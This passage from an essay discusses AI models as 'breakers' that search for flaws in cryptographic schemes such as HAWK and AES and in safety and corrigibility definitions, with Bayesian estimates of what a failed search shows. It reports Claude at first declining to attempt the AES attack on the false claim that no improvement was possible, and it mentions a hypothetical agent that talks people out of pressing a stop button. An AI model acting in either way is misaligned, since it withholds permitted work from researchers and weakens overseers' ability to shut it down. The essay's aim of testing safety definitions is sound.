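The weakness was already partly known. Other researchers had proved that anyone who could find a certain hidden symmetry in HAWK's mathematical structure could attack it, but nobody had determined whether such a symmetry could be found in practice. HAWK's security therefore depended on an assumption that experts had stated but not settled. Several copies of Claude worked on the problem together. One rejected the crucial idea as infeasible, but another worked out how to use it.

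A cryptographer confirmed the result within about five hours of its publication, according to Qtonic Quantum (2026), a company newsletter, and HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme about 17 hours after the announcement. In Lakatos's terms, the withdrawal was surrender. The designers could have kept the scheme and doubled the key size, but that would have removed much of its appeal.

HAWK also had a failure unrelated to this symmetry. Its specification claimed several further security properties based on an earlier analysis, but Dao (2026) refuted that claim in *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK*. Some of these properties must hold even if an attacker chooses the public key, and HAWK's reference software barely checks whether a key is valid. A breaker who examined only how hard it is to recover secret keys would have missed this.

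### What AI breakers can do for safety definitions

HAWK was an ideal target for an AI because it had an exact specification and a clear test of success. Anyone can choose a random key, run the attack and see whether it recovers the key. Anthropic's other main result was harder to check. Claude found a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used encryption method, in about a week, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct. Claude had also declined to try at first because, it said, nobody could improve on the existing attacks. If the researchers had accepted that answer, they might have taken Claude's unwillingness to search as evidence that there was nothing to find.

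A theorem about corrigibility resembles HAWK in that an AI can look for a mathematical model that satisfies every stated assumption but violates the conclusion, and a computer can check the answer. Current AI models should be very good at this, given their record with mathematical conjectures. They can also suggest cases that refute an adequacy claim, but no program can confirm that an agent in such a case is "manipulating" somebody. People have to decide that, and an AI may produce more subtle cases than they can assess. Simple test statements like those in *Formal Conjectures* let a computer do some of this work, because once people have agreed on what a good definition should imply, a prover can look for violations.

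Using several AI breakers helps only if they differ. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, describes a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture in number theory. Twelve rounds of checking by Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no mistake. OSVerify, a checker from Liu's group, then found one, even though it ran on an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OSVerify has one agent propose possible errors and another judge each of them separately. This is a single case from a group with an interest in the result, but it shows that twelve rounds of checking can all miss the same mistake.

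### How much survival shows

Kang and Kim prove that improving how a search guesses attacks cannot make it a general test of safety. Any procedure that tries candidate attacks and eventually stops if none works will pass infinitely many unsafe programs. Their theorem covers procedures meant for every possible program, so it doesn't apply to a complete search of 50,625 small machines. It also doesn't show how often a search will miss a fault in practice.

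If a search finds no counterexample, how much that supports the definition depends on how likely the search was to find a flaw if there was one. Suppose a researcher thinks a new definition has an 80% chance of being flawed, which is not unreasonable given the history of the subject. The table shows what the researcher should believe after a search finds nothing.

| Chance that the search would find an existing flaw | Chance that the definition is flawed after it survives |
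|---|---|
| 10% | 78% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 90% | 29% |

Suppose a definition has an 80% chance of being flawed. If twelve independent searches, each with a 50% chance of finding a flaw if there is one, all find nothing, that chance falls to about 0.1%. But if half of all flaws are of a kind that none of the twelve could detect, it can't fall below about 67%, however many more searches of the same kind the researcher runs.

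Researchers can estimate a breaker's strength by planting flaws in a definition, such as removing a necessary condition or reversing a sign, and measuring how often the breaker finds them. The flaws should be new, since an AI model's training data may include Harms's formula or the mechanical arm. A breaker that finds 18 out of 20 has roughly a 90% chance of finding others like them. If the designer of the stop button deleted the latch and a breaker noticed, that would show some skill at finding missing conditions, but the breaker might still overlook an agent that talks people out of pressing the button.
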